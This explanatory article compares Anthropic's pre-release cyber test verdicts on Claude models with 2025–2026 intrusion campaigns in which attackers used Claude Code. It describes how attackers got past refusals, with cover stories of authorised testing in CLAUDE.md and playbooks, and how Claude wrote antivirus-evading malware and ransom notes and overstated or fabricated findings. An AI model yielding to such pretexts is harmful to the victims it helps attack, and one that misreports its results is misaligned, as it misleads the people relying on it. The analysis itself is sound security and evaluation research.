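# Cyber test verdicts on Claude models compared with the 2025 intrusion campaigns that used them

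## What the tests, the verdicts and the campaigns are

Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude family of large language models. The models can write and run software, a skill that can also help someone break into a computer. Before releasing a new model, Anthropic therefore tests how well it can hack and publishes a conclusion about the danger. US and UK government institutes have run their own tests on some Claude models.

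In 2025 attackers used Claude for real break-ins. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who stole data from at least 17 organisations and extorted them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations. These campaigns can be compared with testers' findings on what Claude can do for an attacker.

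A verdict is the conclusion an assessor draws from cyber tests about the risk a model poses. For example, an assessor might score a model as solving half the challenges and conclude that it poses no catastrophic risk. To reach that verdict, the assessor has to judge how much that ability would help a criminal or a spy, and the judgment can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

### System cards and safety levels

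Anthropic publishes its verdicts in system cards. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report the model's safety tests and the reasons for releasing it. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models has 124 pages, about seven of them on hacking.

The card also describes how the company reached its release decision. The in-house Frontier Red Team tested several versions of each model, including some without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. A second internal team criticised the findings. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards each model needed. They had the scores of every version tested, but the card mostly reports those of the released version.

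Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets the rules for that decision and links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a model must have. Version 2.2 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and sorts safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-2, the baseline, includes training the model to refuse harmful requests and detecting misuse automatically. ASL-3 is stricter and requires safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, as well as security that protects the model from theft by most non-state attackers. Before October 2024, Anthropic applied the term to models as well as safeguards, but since then the levels have described only safeguards.

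A model moves up a tier when it reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that Anthropic has specified in advance, or when the company cannot show that the model falls short of it. Version 2.2 has thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for automating AI research. It has none for hacking. Anthropic put "cyber operations" on a separate list of abilities that it would keep assessing, and left open what result would call for stronger safeguards. A cyber verdict from 2025 is therefore an expert judgement with no fixed pass mark behind it, which makes it harder to prove wrong. (Anthropic has since rewritten the policy; version 3.0 of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from 24 February 2026.)

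### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

Most of the scores come from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security exercises in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string called the flag.

In an invented example, testers build a small website for a library, where members log in to see their loans. They put the flag, the text "blue-heron-41", in a record that only the librarian should be able to open, and leave one mistake in the site's code. The model gets the site's address, a copy of the code and an instruction to find the flag. It reads the code, finds a page that doesn't check who is requesting a record, uses that page to open the librarian's record and submits the flag. A program awards one point if the submitted text is correct and none otherwise.

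The exercise is well defined and easy to repeat and mark. It also makes the model's task easier, because the setup reveals that a weakness exists and roughly where to look, and nobody at the library is watching the logs.

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from four competitions, which testers use to compare models. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, graded each challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the 2024 models solved no challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues wrote that a CTF typically exercises one skill in a self-contained setting, whereas a real attack may chain several weaknesses together, but that carefully chosen CTFs can still stand in for real attacks. The 2025 campaigns provide evidence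 of how far they can.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. Testers often report pass@k, the share of challenges a model solves at least once in k attempts, and Anthropic reported its Claude 4 results at pass@30. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each try, and the tries are independent. Its chance of at least one success in 30 tries is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The 96% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry without consequence, but the 10% is a better guide if the first mistake will set off an alarm.

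A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines for practising or testing multi-step attacks. In a range, the library's website would be only the entry point to a network of staff computers, a file server and a backup system, and a password from one machine might work on the next. The model has to discover the layout, keep track of what it has tried and recover from dead ends, perhaps over hundreds of commands. Anthropic used three ranges of 25 to 50 machines each for Claude Opus 4, and treated such network challenges as the main indicators of catastrophic risk. It used single challenges in areas such as web security mainly to gauge lesser dangers, such as ransomware.

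The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called "The Last Ones" that imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI's account of tests from spring 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later found that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. But a range is an easier target than a well-run company. AISI points out that its ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for actions that would have triggered security alerts.

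### The stages of an intrusion

A real intrusion usually begins with scouting. The attacker finds out which machines an organisation exposes to the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee who falls for a trick. Once inside, the attacker steals credentials, which are the passwords, keys and certificates that identify legitimate users to a machine. The attacker uses these to move from one machine to another (lateral movement) until they reach something worth having. Finally, the attacker works out which of many thousands of files have any value and takes the data. If the aim is extortion, the attacker also has to write a ransom demand.

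Throughout all of this, the attacker also tries to stay hidden (evasion) and to keep a way back in if someone changes a password or restarts a machine (persistence).

Security teams have formal versions of this sequence. One of them, the defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain, has seven stages and divides the work of getting in more finely. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (March 2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it to check what AI tests cover. Drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in real attacks, they concluded that tests focus heavily on exploiting flaws and often neglect scouting, evasion and persistence, where models also show significant potential. The paper was published before either campaign came to light and concerns the field in general, so it cannot show what Anthropic's own tests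 missed, but it does give a reason to go through the campaigns stage by stage.

### Claude Code, harnesses and elicitation

Both attackers worked with Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells to ordinary developers. It runs in a terminal, the window where a user types commands to a computer. A language model by itself only produces text. Claude Code runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, and the model then writes the next command. To repair a failing program, for example, the model might run the program's tests, read the error message, change a line in the relevant file and run the tests again. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the tool can run anything the user could run from the command line, so it can run a network scanner as well as a text editor.

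Users can have Claude Code ask before each command or let it continue unattended for dozens of steps. They can also keep standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the tool loads at the start of every session. Anthropic found that GTG-2002 kept attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing in that file.

Testers use the same kind of loop. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs out in three steps. At time t the agent has a memory mₜ, from which the model produces a response rₜ containing an action aₜ:

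(rₜ, aₜ) = Act(mₜ)

The software carries out the action on the computer, whose state changes from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, and returns an observation oₜ:

(sₜ, oₜ) = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The response and the observation then go into the memory for the next round:

mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ)

Only the first step depends directly on the model. The rest depends on the harness (also called scaffolding), the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its progress and determines what it is asked next. Claude Code is a harness, and an attacker can build a larger one around it, as GTG-1002 did.

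The harness, the software that testers put around a model, can change the result completely. In *Incalmo*, Singer and colleagues (2025) had leading models attack 40 simulated networks. The models largely failed on their own, even with the best existing techniques. The researchers then used their own harness, which lets the model pick broad actions and leaves the detailed commands to other software. With it, models reached the critical data in 37 of the 40 networks. Smaller and cheaper models also succeeded in most of them, and the researchers judged that the harness's design mattered more than the model's size. A finding that a model cannot attack a network is therefore incomplete without a description of the harness used.

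Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget. Poor elicitation produces low scores that look like a lack of ability. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic had to allow for the resources of a realistic attacker, including harnesses, expert prompting and further training, before concluding that a model was below a formal threshold. The requirement did not cover hacking, which had no formal threshold.

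Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets people carry out attacks that used to be beyond them, from throughput uplift, which lets people who could already attack do it faster or against more victims. A CTF score doesn't directly measure either kind, because nobody has tested the same attacker without the model. The campaigns lack this comparison too, since GTG-1002 has no counterpart that worked by hand.

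### Three candidate answers

The verdicts may have underestimated what the models could do. The best evidence would be an attacker getting a model to complete, unaided, a task it had failed in testing. Later tests would also be evidence if a better harness or a bigger budget raised that model's scores substantially. A successful intrusion is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person may have done the hard part. Anthropic estimated that the human operators of GTG-1002 supplied 10 to 20% of the effort, and they approved the important steps.

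Alternatively, the tests may have measured skills other than the ones attackers needed. The scores would then be accurate but of limited use. This explanation is more likely if the campaigns relied on work that CTFs hardly cover, such as scanning thousands of machines or sorting stolen files, and if the attackers used well-known tools and didn't need the ingenuity that hard challenges require. It is less likely if the campaigns and the tests required much the same skills.

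The verdicts may also have been broadly right. Anthropic concluded that the Claude 4 models lacked "catastrophically risky capabilities" in hacking, which is a narrower claim than saying criminals would find them useless. If the verdicts were right, the campaigns should have caused less harm than the company meant by catastrophic, and the models should have struggled with roughly the same tasks in the campaigns as in the tests. People should also still have been making the decisions that the tests suggested a model could not make alone.

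More than one of these answers can be true. A verdict could be correct as worded and still rest on tests that missed most of what mattered. The evidence also has a bias that is hard to correct, because Anthropic wrote both the system cards and the main accounts of the campaigns. It could see only what passed through Claude, so most of what the attackers did by other means is missing. A campaign can count for or against a verdict only if we know which model the attackers were using, because Anthropic offered several in 2025, with different scores and safeguards.

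## Dating the campaigns and identifying the models behind them

Anthropic named Claude Code in its accounts of both campaigns but gave no model version. Claude Code users can switch between several Claude models, so the tool's name doesn't identify the model an attacker used. The campaign dates narrow the choice, since outsiders cannot use a model before its release. Most of these dates come from the accounts of the campaigns.

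### GTG-2002

At the start of the extortion campaign, Claude Code searched for weak targets by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways staff use to reach an organisation's network from outside. It also wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and type of equipment. The criminal picked victims from these results. Anthropic found that the victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

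During the break-ins, Claude Code identified the most important servers, extracted several sets of credentials and gave real-time advice on reaching more machines. It also wrote malware. When the first attempts to get a tool past Windows' built-in antivirus failed, Claude Code supplied new disguises, such as making the tool look like a legitimate Microsoft program. It took and sorted data from victims including a defence contractor and a financial institution. The data contained Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents under US arms-export controls.

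GTG-2002 threatened to publish its victims' files rather than encrypting them and selling back the key, as ransomware gangs usually do. Claude Code analysed the stolen financial data to set a ransom, and drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its records or threatening individuals named in them. It then wrote each victim a ransom note that quoted the victim's finances and staff numbers and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The notes appeared on screen when the victims' machines started up. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic's summary of the case mentions occasional demands above $500,000. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

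The criminal set the method in advance, mainly through the standing instructions in the CLAUDE.md file. Besides the cover story, the file ranked types of target, listed techniques for each stage and gave a seven-step checklist for every new network. In at least some cases the criminal also supplied the login details for the first break-in. Within those limits, Claude Code made choices, including how to get into a network and which data to take. Anthropic later wrote that people had still been directing the operation. Outsiders can't check how much the criminal decided and how much Claude Code did, because Anthropic published simulated versions of the instruction file, session summaries and ransom notes instead of the originals.

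The number of victims is approximate. Anthropic wrote that the campaign had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, so some of the 17 may have escaped serious harm, and Anthropic may have missed other victims.

### GTG-1002

The Chinese state-sponsored group put much of its own effort into a harness, software that took a target from a human operator, split the attack into small technical jobs, gave each job to a separate instance of Claude and stored the results between sessions. The harness connected to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Most of those tools were open-source programs that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. In an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's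 threat intelligence team, said that people built the harness and that building it was the hardest part of the operation.

The operators chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Claude scouted several of them at once and kept separate records for each. In one successful break-in, it mapped the target's whole internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems without step-by-step direction.

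Human operators stepped in when the attack was about to escalate. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. An operator then spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another example, Claude worked for two to six hours inside a database. It logged in with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the results by intelligence value. The operator needed five to twenty minutes to review the results and approve what the group would take. Operators also had to authorise the use of stolen credentials on further machines.

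In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It also estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure measures only the amount of work, not how much the human part mattered.

Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* put the number at four. Through these intrusions, the group obtained proprietary information, user credentials and details of the victims' system configurations. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its continuing access to other teams, so the damage may have continued after Claude's involvement ended.

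Claude also reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic's accounts differ on how often this happened. In November 2025 the company wrote that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. A month later Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, testified to Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated", citing false credentials as an example. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) includes his testimony.

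Graham also said that the campaign needed a person at several decision points to advance, and that it produced no attack techniques new to security specialists. He still gave a preliminary estimate that Claude, under one human operator, had done the work of a ten-person team.

### The Vietnam campaign and GTG-5004

Anthropic's August 2025 report covers two other relevant cases. In the first, a Chinese attacker used Claude for nine months against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. Claude wrote programs to scan Vietnamese networks and attack websites, helped crack passwords, and analysed scouting results to plan the next moves. Anthropic found that the attacker had used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. The attacker appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems.

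Claude acted more like an assistant here than in the two main campaigns. The attacker already knew Windows, Linux, web applications and databases well, so it is hard to tell which parts of the campaign would have failed without the model. Anthropic found this attacker through ad hoc threat hunting, as it had GTG-2002. Its automatic systems had not been built to catch either, and similar campaigns could have gone unnoticed.

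By contrast, GTG-5004, a British ransomware seller, seemed unable to write the encryption, or the code that hides ransomware from security software, without Claude's help. The products still worked well enough to sell on criminal forums. The basic ransomware cost $400, a package that added a web console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool that disguises programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic described the sale of these tools but no break-ins by the seller, so the case is evidence about writing malicious software and provides little evidence about whether Claude could find its way through a live network.

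### The Mexican government intrusions

Another campaign began in December 2025 and came to light in 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, was searching online for traces of recent attacks when it found material an attacker had left publicly accessible, including long conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit concluded that the attacker had broken into Mexico's federal tax authority, its national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

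Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Gambit found evidence of attacks on at least 20 vulnerabilities. Claude also wrote thousands of reports on which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use. The attacker set the goal of collecting as many government identities as possible and asked Claude where else to find them, so Claude may have suggested some of the victims. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got past the refusals by posing as a legitimate tester and later by supplying a detailed playbook.

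When Claude got stuck, the attacker turned to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Gambit reported that ChatGPT gave advice on moving through networks and the chance of detection. OpenAI replied that its tools had refused the attempts that broke its rules. If Gambit is right, some of the campaign's success was due to ChatGPT rather than Claude.

Gambit followed its February announcement with a technical report in April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* drew on both and reported that the attacks hit nine agencies and ran until mid-February 2026. The February coverage had described about a month of activity. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reported that Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. The two outlets differ on whether the attacker was a single hacker (SC Media)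 or a small group (Live Science).

Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including material tied to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, dead people or duplicates. Some of the supposed victims dispute Gambit's account. The electoral institute told reporters that it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. Gambit also had a commercial interest in publicity, as it published the findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Claude's involvement is better supported, because Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the attacker had got around Claude's safeguards.

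### Release dates and candidate models

The table compares the campaign dates with the release dates of Anthropic's main models. "Likely" means a model was among the newest available at the time. "Unlikely" means newer models had already superseded it, though an attacker could have had reasons to keep using it. The table omits Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models, which Claude Code can also use.

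| Model | Release | GTG-5004 (selling by 17 January 2025) | Vietnam (nine months, reported August 2025) | GTG-2002 (mid-2025) | GTG-1002 (September 2025) | Mexico (from December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | Likely for the first product | Likely in the early months | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Later products only | Likely in the later months | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely |
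| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Later products only | Possible near the end | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Possible only at the very end | Possible only at the very end | Only if still active in August | Likely | Possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No | No | No | Very unlikely | Likely |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | No | No | No | No | Likely |

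The dates for GTG-5004 put the clearest limit on which model could have been used. The ransomware seller's first known advertisement dates from 17 January 2025, more than five weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. If Claude helped to write the product on sale that day, the model was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet or an older one. Anthropic described the ransomware as growing more sophisticated with continued prompting, so the seller may have used newer models for later versions.

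The Vietnam campaign had lasted nine months when Anthropic reported it in August 2025. It must have begun by the end of November 2024, or earlier if it ended before the report. At the start, the attacker therefore had access to no Claude model more capable than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The campaign probably spanned two or three generations of Claude, so no single test verdict can be matched to it.

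Anthropic's dates for GTG-2002 appear to conflict. In August it wrote that the campaign had reached 17 organisations "in just the last month", which taken literally means July and August. In November it wrote that it had identified the case in June. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is that investigators found the campaign in June, wrote it up soon afterwards, and didn't update the phrase before publication. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

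The conflict makes less difference to identifying the model than one might expect. If Anthropic found the campaign on 1 June and the month it described began on 1 May, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the newest model for the first three weeks, and the criminal could have used Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 for the last ten days. If Anthropic found the campaign after 22 June, the Claude 4 models were available for the whole month. Opus 4.1 is a candidate only if the attacks continued into August. The campaign may have started before the month that Anthropic described, but not before 24 February 2025, when Claude Code was first released alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

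The dates for GTG-1002 are firmer. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September, and Graham testified that this was within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, so the attacks began around the start of September at the earliest. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts, which puts the end at about 25 September, a few days before Sonnet 4.5 came out.

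One detail is hard to reconcile with that window. Klein told CyberScoop that the group had appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday in the middle of the operation, which he cited as evidence of a Chinese origin, and Graham also mentioned national holidays in his testimony. But China had no public holiday in September 2025. The Dragon Boat holiday ended on 2 June and the National Day holiday began on 1 October. The group may have been using its accounts for preparation since the spring, or a few accounts may have stayed active into October, after the release of Sonnet 4.5. Klein may also have meant a lesser occasion, such as the 3 September commemoration of the end of the Second World War. Because of this small uncertainty, the table lists Sonnet 4.5 as "very unlikely" rather than "no".

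Anthropic's summary contains evidence against the oldest candidate. The company wrote in November 2025 that the attack relied on features of AI models that had been absent or far less developed a year earlier, when its newest Sonnet was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Graham also thought the group had probably chosen Claude for its advanced coding and its ability to act on its own, which suggests recent models. Neither remark helps distinguish Opus 4.1 from Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. The group ran many instances of Claude through many accounts, and it could have used an expensive model for planning and a cheaper one for routine scanning.

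Later publications do not identify the model version either. Graham's description of the campaign to Congress and MITRE ATT&CK's entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* both name Claude Code but give no version. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers newer operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It attributes the cyber operations among them to Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but each of these product lines has several versions.

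The Mexican attacker could have used Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 from the first day. If the attacks lasted until mid-February, Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was available for the final days. An Anthropic representative described Opus 4.6 to reporters as a new model with better protection against misuse, which suggests that the attacker mostly used an earlier model. Either way, the verdicts from May 2025 are the wrong ones to compare with this campaign.

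Of the two main campaigns, the best candidates for GTG-2002 are Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and the best candidates for GTG-1002 are those two and Opus 4.1. If a conclusion holds for all three models, it doesn't matter which one was used, but any conclusion that depends on a difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 requires knowing the model.

### Doubts about the incident reports

Anthropic wrote both the verdicts and the main incident reports, and it has conflicting interests in them. Because it has declared its models free of catastrophic risk, it has a reason to play down what criminals did with them. But it also sells those models, and a story in which Claude does the work of ten hackers is a kind of advertisement. In the same testimony in which Graham described the campaign, he asked Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and a Chinese attack helps make the case for that policy.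 These interests make it hard to tell whether the accounts exaggerate or understate what happened.

Several security experts suspected exaggeration. The researcher Daniel Card called the November report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont, another researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that defenders use to recognise an attack. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing security products could already detect them. Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with. His reply answers the charge that the company kept the evidence to itself, but the public still cannot check that evidence.

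Anthropic accepts Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar. Its report describes a reliance on common open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the methods were not new. The disagreement is over whether it matters that a model operated the tools. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some researchers had found in their own work that AI agents could not yet finish multi-step tasks without human input and did not automate attacks much better than decades-old hacking software. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could get them to do.

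Tentler's doubt is reasonable for a person typing requests into Claude Code, but weaker for a group with a purpose-built harness. In the Incalmo experiments, models that largely failed without a suitable harness did much better with one. A harness could also explain how GTG-1002 got results that other users did not. Klein's remark that the harness was the hardest part fits this explanation.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but pointed out that readers still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools would have done as well. She also found it unclear how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's output was. Anthropic had offered only a rough estimate of four to six critical human decisions per campaign, and had given no error rate for Claude. In testimony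 a month later, Graham listed the kinds of decisions people made and the kinds of errors Claude made, but didn't count either. Anthropic has given overall figures, such as Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work, but not the logs or counting method behind them.

In its first announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. The corrected rate is lower by a factor of hundreds or more, though still too fast for a person at a keyboard. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the error quickly, but the error is a reason to treat its other estimates as approximate, particularly those that outsiders couldn't check.

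The attackers' identity is also disputed. Anthropic based its attribution on the group's infrastructure, targets and working hours, which Klein gave as nine to six with weekends off. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely watched model when they had private ones. She suggested that they had wanted to be noticed, but offered no direct evidence. The attackers' identity matters to the comparison mainly because a skilled and well-funded group can get more out of a model than a beginner can.

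MITRE's entry does little to corroborate the November report, since it follows Anthropic's account closely and adds no new victims or evidence. The Mexican case is better support. Gambit worked from the attacker's own records and found that Claude Code ran about three quarters of the remote commands, which is close to Anthropic's description of GTG-1002. By September 2026 Anthropic was also reporting that the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. These cases make it more believable that a model did most of the hands-on work in September 2025, but they can't confirm the figures for GTG-1002 because they involve later attacks and probably newer models.

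## Reading Anthropic's verdicts before the campaigns

Anthropic published hacking test results for all the models likely used in the campaigns when it released them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had the fullest tests, in May 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which GTG-2002 could have used in its first weeks, has a system card from February, and Opus 4.1 has a short addendum from August. In each document, Anthropic counted the challenges a model had solved and drew a conclusion about how dangerous the model was, but it never stated what count would have changed that conclusion.

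### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

According to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, Claude had already gone in less than a year from solving under a quarter of the Intercode challenges, a public set of simple hacking tests written for high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of them. Anthropic developed harder challenges with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular.

Irregular also devised the difficulty scale, SOLVE, which runs from 0 to 10. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, an assessor rates how hard it is to read the challenge's code, find the flaw and exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge is needed. A formula combines the four ratings into a score close to the highest of them. Challenges that score below 4 are "easy", within reach of a newcomer to security research. Medium challenges (4 to 6.9) suit an experienced researcher, and hard ones (7 to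 8.9) suit an expert.

Irregular calls the SOLVE score a structured judgement rather than an objective measurement. It checked the scale against 16 challenges from an Australian competition, and the scores correlated fairly well with the number of teams that had solved each one (R² of about 0.83 on a logarithmic scale). But that version of SOLVE did not cover simulated network attacks, so the easy and medium labels Anthropic gave its network challenges are less well supported than its other labels.

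Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the cyber tests in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. It solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones at least once in up to 30 attempts. The older model, which may have written GTG-5004's first ransomware, had solved 11 easy and 2 medium ones. On Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of the 34 challenges that Anthropic ran, and the older model solved 14.

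The results varied much more by skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 7 of 8 challenges on web applications and 3 of 4 on cryptography. It solved 5 of 13 in binary exploitation, which means taking over a running program through a flaw such as a memory error. In reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code, it solved none of 4. It also solved none of the 4 network challenges, in which the solver has to explore several connected machines and break into them. Anthropic found that the model had trouble chaining steps together on its own, though it thought more detailed guidance might have helped. (The remaining solves came from simulated networks that the model attacked through a specialised harness.)

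A tester and an attacker can value the same behaviour differently, as one of the binary challenges shows. The model couldn't connect to the server it was supposed to attack, so it wrote its own copy, with the same flaw, to practise on. It then searched the machine it was working on and found the flag in a file. Anthropic called this a way to "cheat", since the model had not exploited the intended weakness, but an attacker who found a password this way could still use it.

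Anthropic did not run the hard challenges because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not succeeded widely on the medium ones. It released the model under ASL-2, the baseline safeguards. The model's system card has no separate verdict on hacking as firm as the one Anthropic gave in May. Anthropic wrote that it was still uncertain whether the help a model could give attackers would be a catastrophic risk. Irregular wrote that it had found the model "responsibly secure", a phrase it did not define.

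### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models on challenges of all three difficulties. It estimated that an easy challenge would take one person less than an hour and a half, a medium one up to four hours and a hard one much longer. Its February estimates were three hours for an easy challenge and up to five for a medium one, although the same SOLVE scores separated the difficulty levels. Anthropic described the newer estimates as very rough. They also aren't comparable with the times in Cybench, where Zhang and colleagues recorded the fastest team's time in a competition rather than a typical individual's.

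The model worked on a Kali Linux machine, which comes with standard tools for security testing. It had a code editor and could keep several terminal sessions open. Its tools included Metasploit, a library of ready-made exploits, and Ghidra, which turns compiled programs back into readable code. This setup was competent but basic, close to what a single user of Claude Code could put together and much simpler than the harness GTG-1002 built. Anthropic watched for refusals and saw no sign that they had lowered the scores.

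The table gives the share of challenges each model solved at least once in 30 attempts.

| Type of challenge | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4: easy, medium, hard | Sonnet 4: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12/15 | 11/15 | 11/11, 1/2, 0/2 | 10/11, 1/2, 0/2 |
| Cryptography | 8/22 | 7/22 | 4/7, 2/6, 2/9 | 4/7, 1/6, 2/9 |
| Binary exploitation | 5/9 | 3/9 | 4/5, 1/2, 0/2 | 3/5, 0/2, 0/2 |
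| Reverse engineering | 4/8 | 3/8 | 3/5, 0/2, 1/1 | 3/5, 0/2, 0/1 |
| Network | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/1, 1/3, none set | 1/1, 0/3, none set |
| Sum of the five types | 31/58 | 25/58 | 23/29, 5/15, 3/14 | 21/29, 2/15, 2/14 |
| Cybench (overlaps with the rows above) | 22/39 | 22/39 | not given | not given |

Both models solved most of the easy challenges but far fewer of the medium and hard ones. Opus 4 solved about four fifths of the easy challenges, a third of the medium ones and a fifth of the hard ones. The total score is a poor guide to how well a model could carry out an intrusion, because 22 of the 58 challenges test cryptography and only 4 test networks. Anthropic regarded the network challenges as the closest to real operations, but with only four of them, one extra solve raises the network score by 25 percentage points.

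Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tied on Cybench, so Opus 4's lead probably came mostly from the challenges Anthropic had developed with its partners. Those challenges also had an advantage over Cybench, because the Claude 4 models may have seen some of Cybench's answers in training. All the Cybench challenges date from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, the organisers had published detailed solutions, and the models learned from web pages collected up to March 2025. Zhang and colleagues had already warned that they could not rule out the same problem for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the Claude 4 models did see answers, their Cybench scores exaggerate what they could do against an unfamiliar system.

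Both models solved an easy network challenge, and Opus 4 also solved a medium one. No Claude model had previously solved a network challenge without a specialised harness, and Anthropic wrote in the card that any success in these settings was significant. It also considered the improvement consistent with better coding and longer independent work, and expected later models to improve further.

It concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". In a shorter account for general readers, dated 3 June 2025, Anthropic (2025) added that the gains were in line with Claude's general progress and were not "a dangerous leap".

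That explanation is limited because it covers only how fast the models had improved, while attackers benefit from how capable the models have become. A model can become dangerous through steady, predictable improvement.

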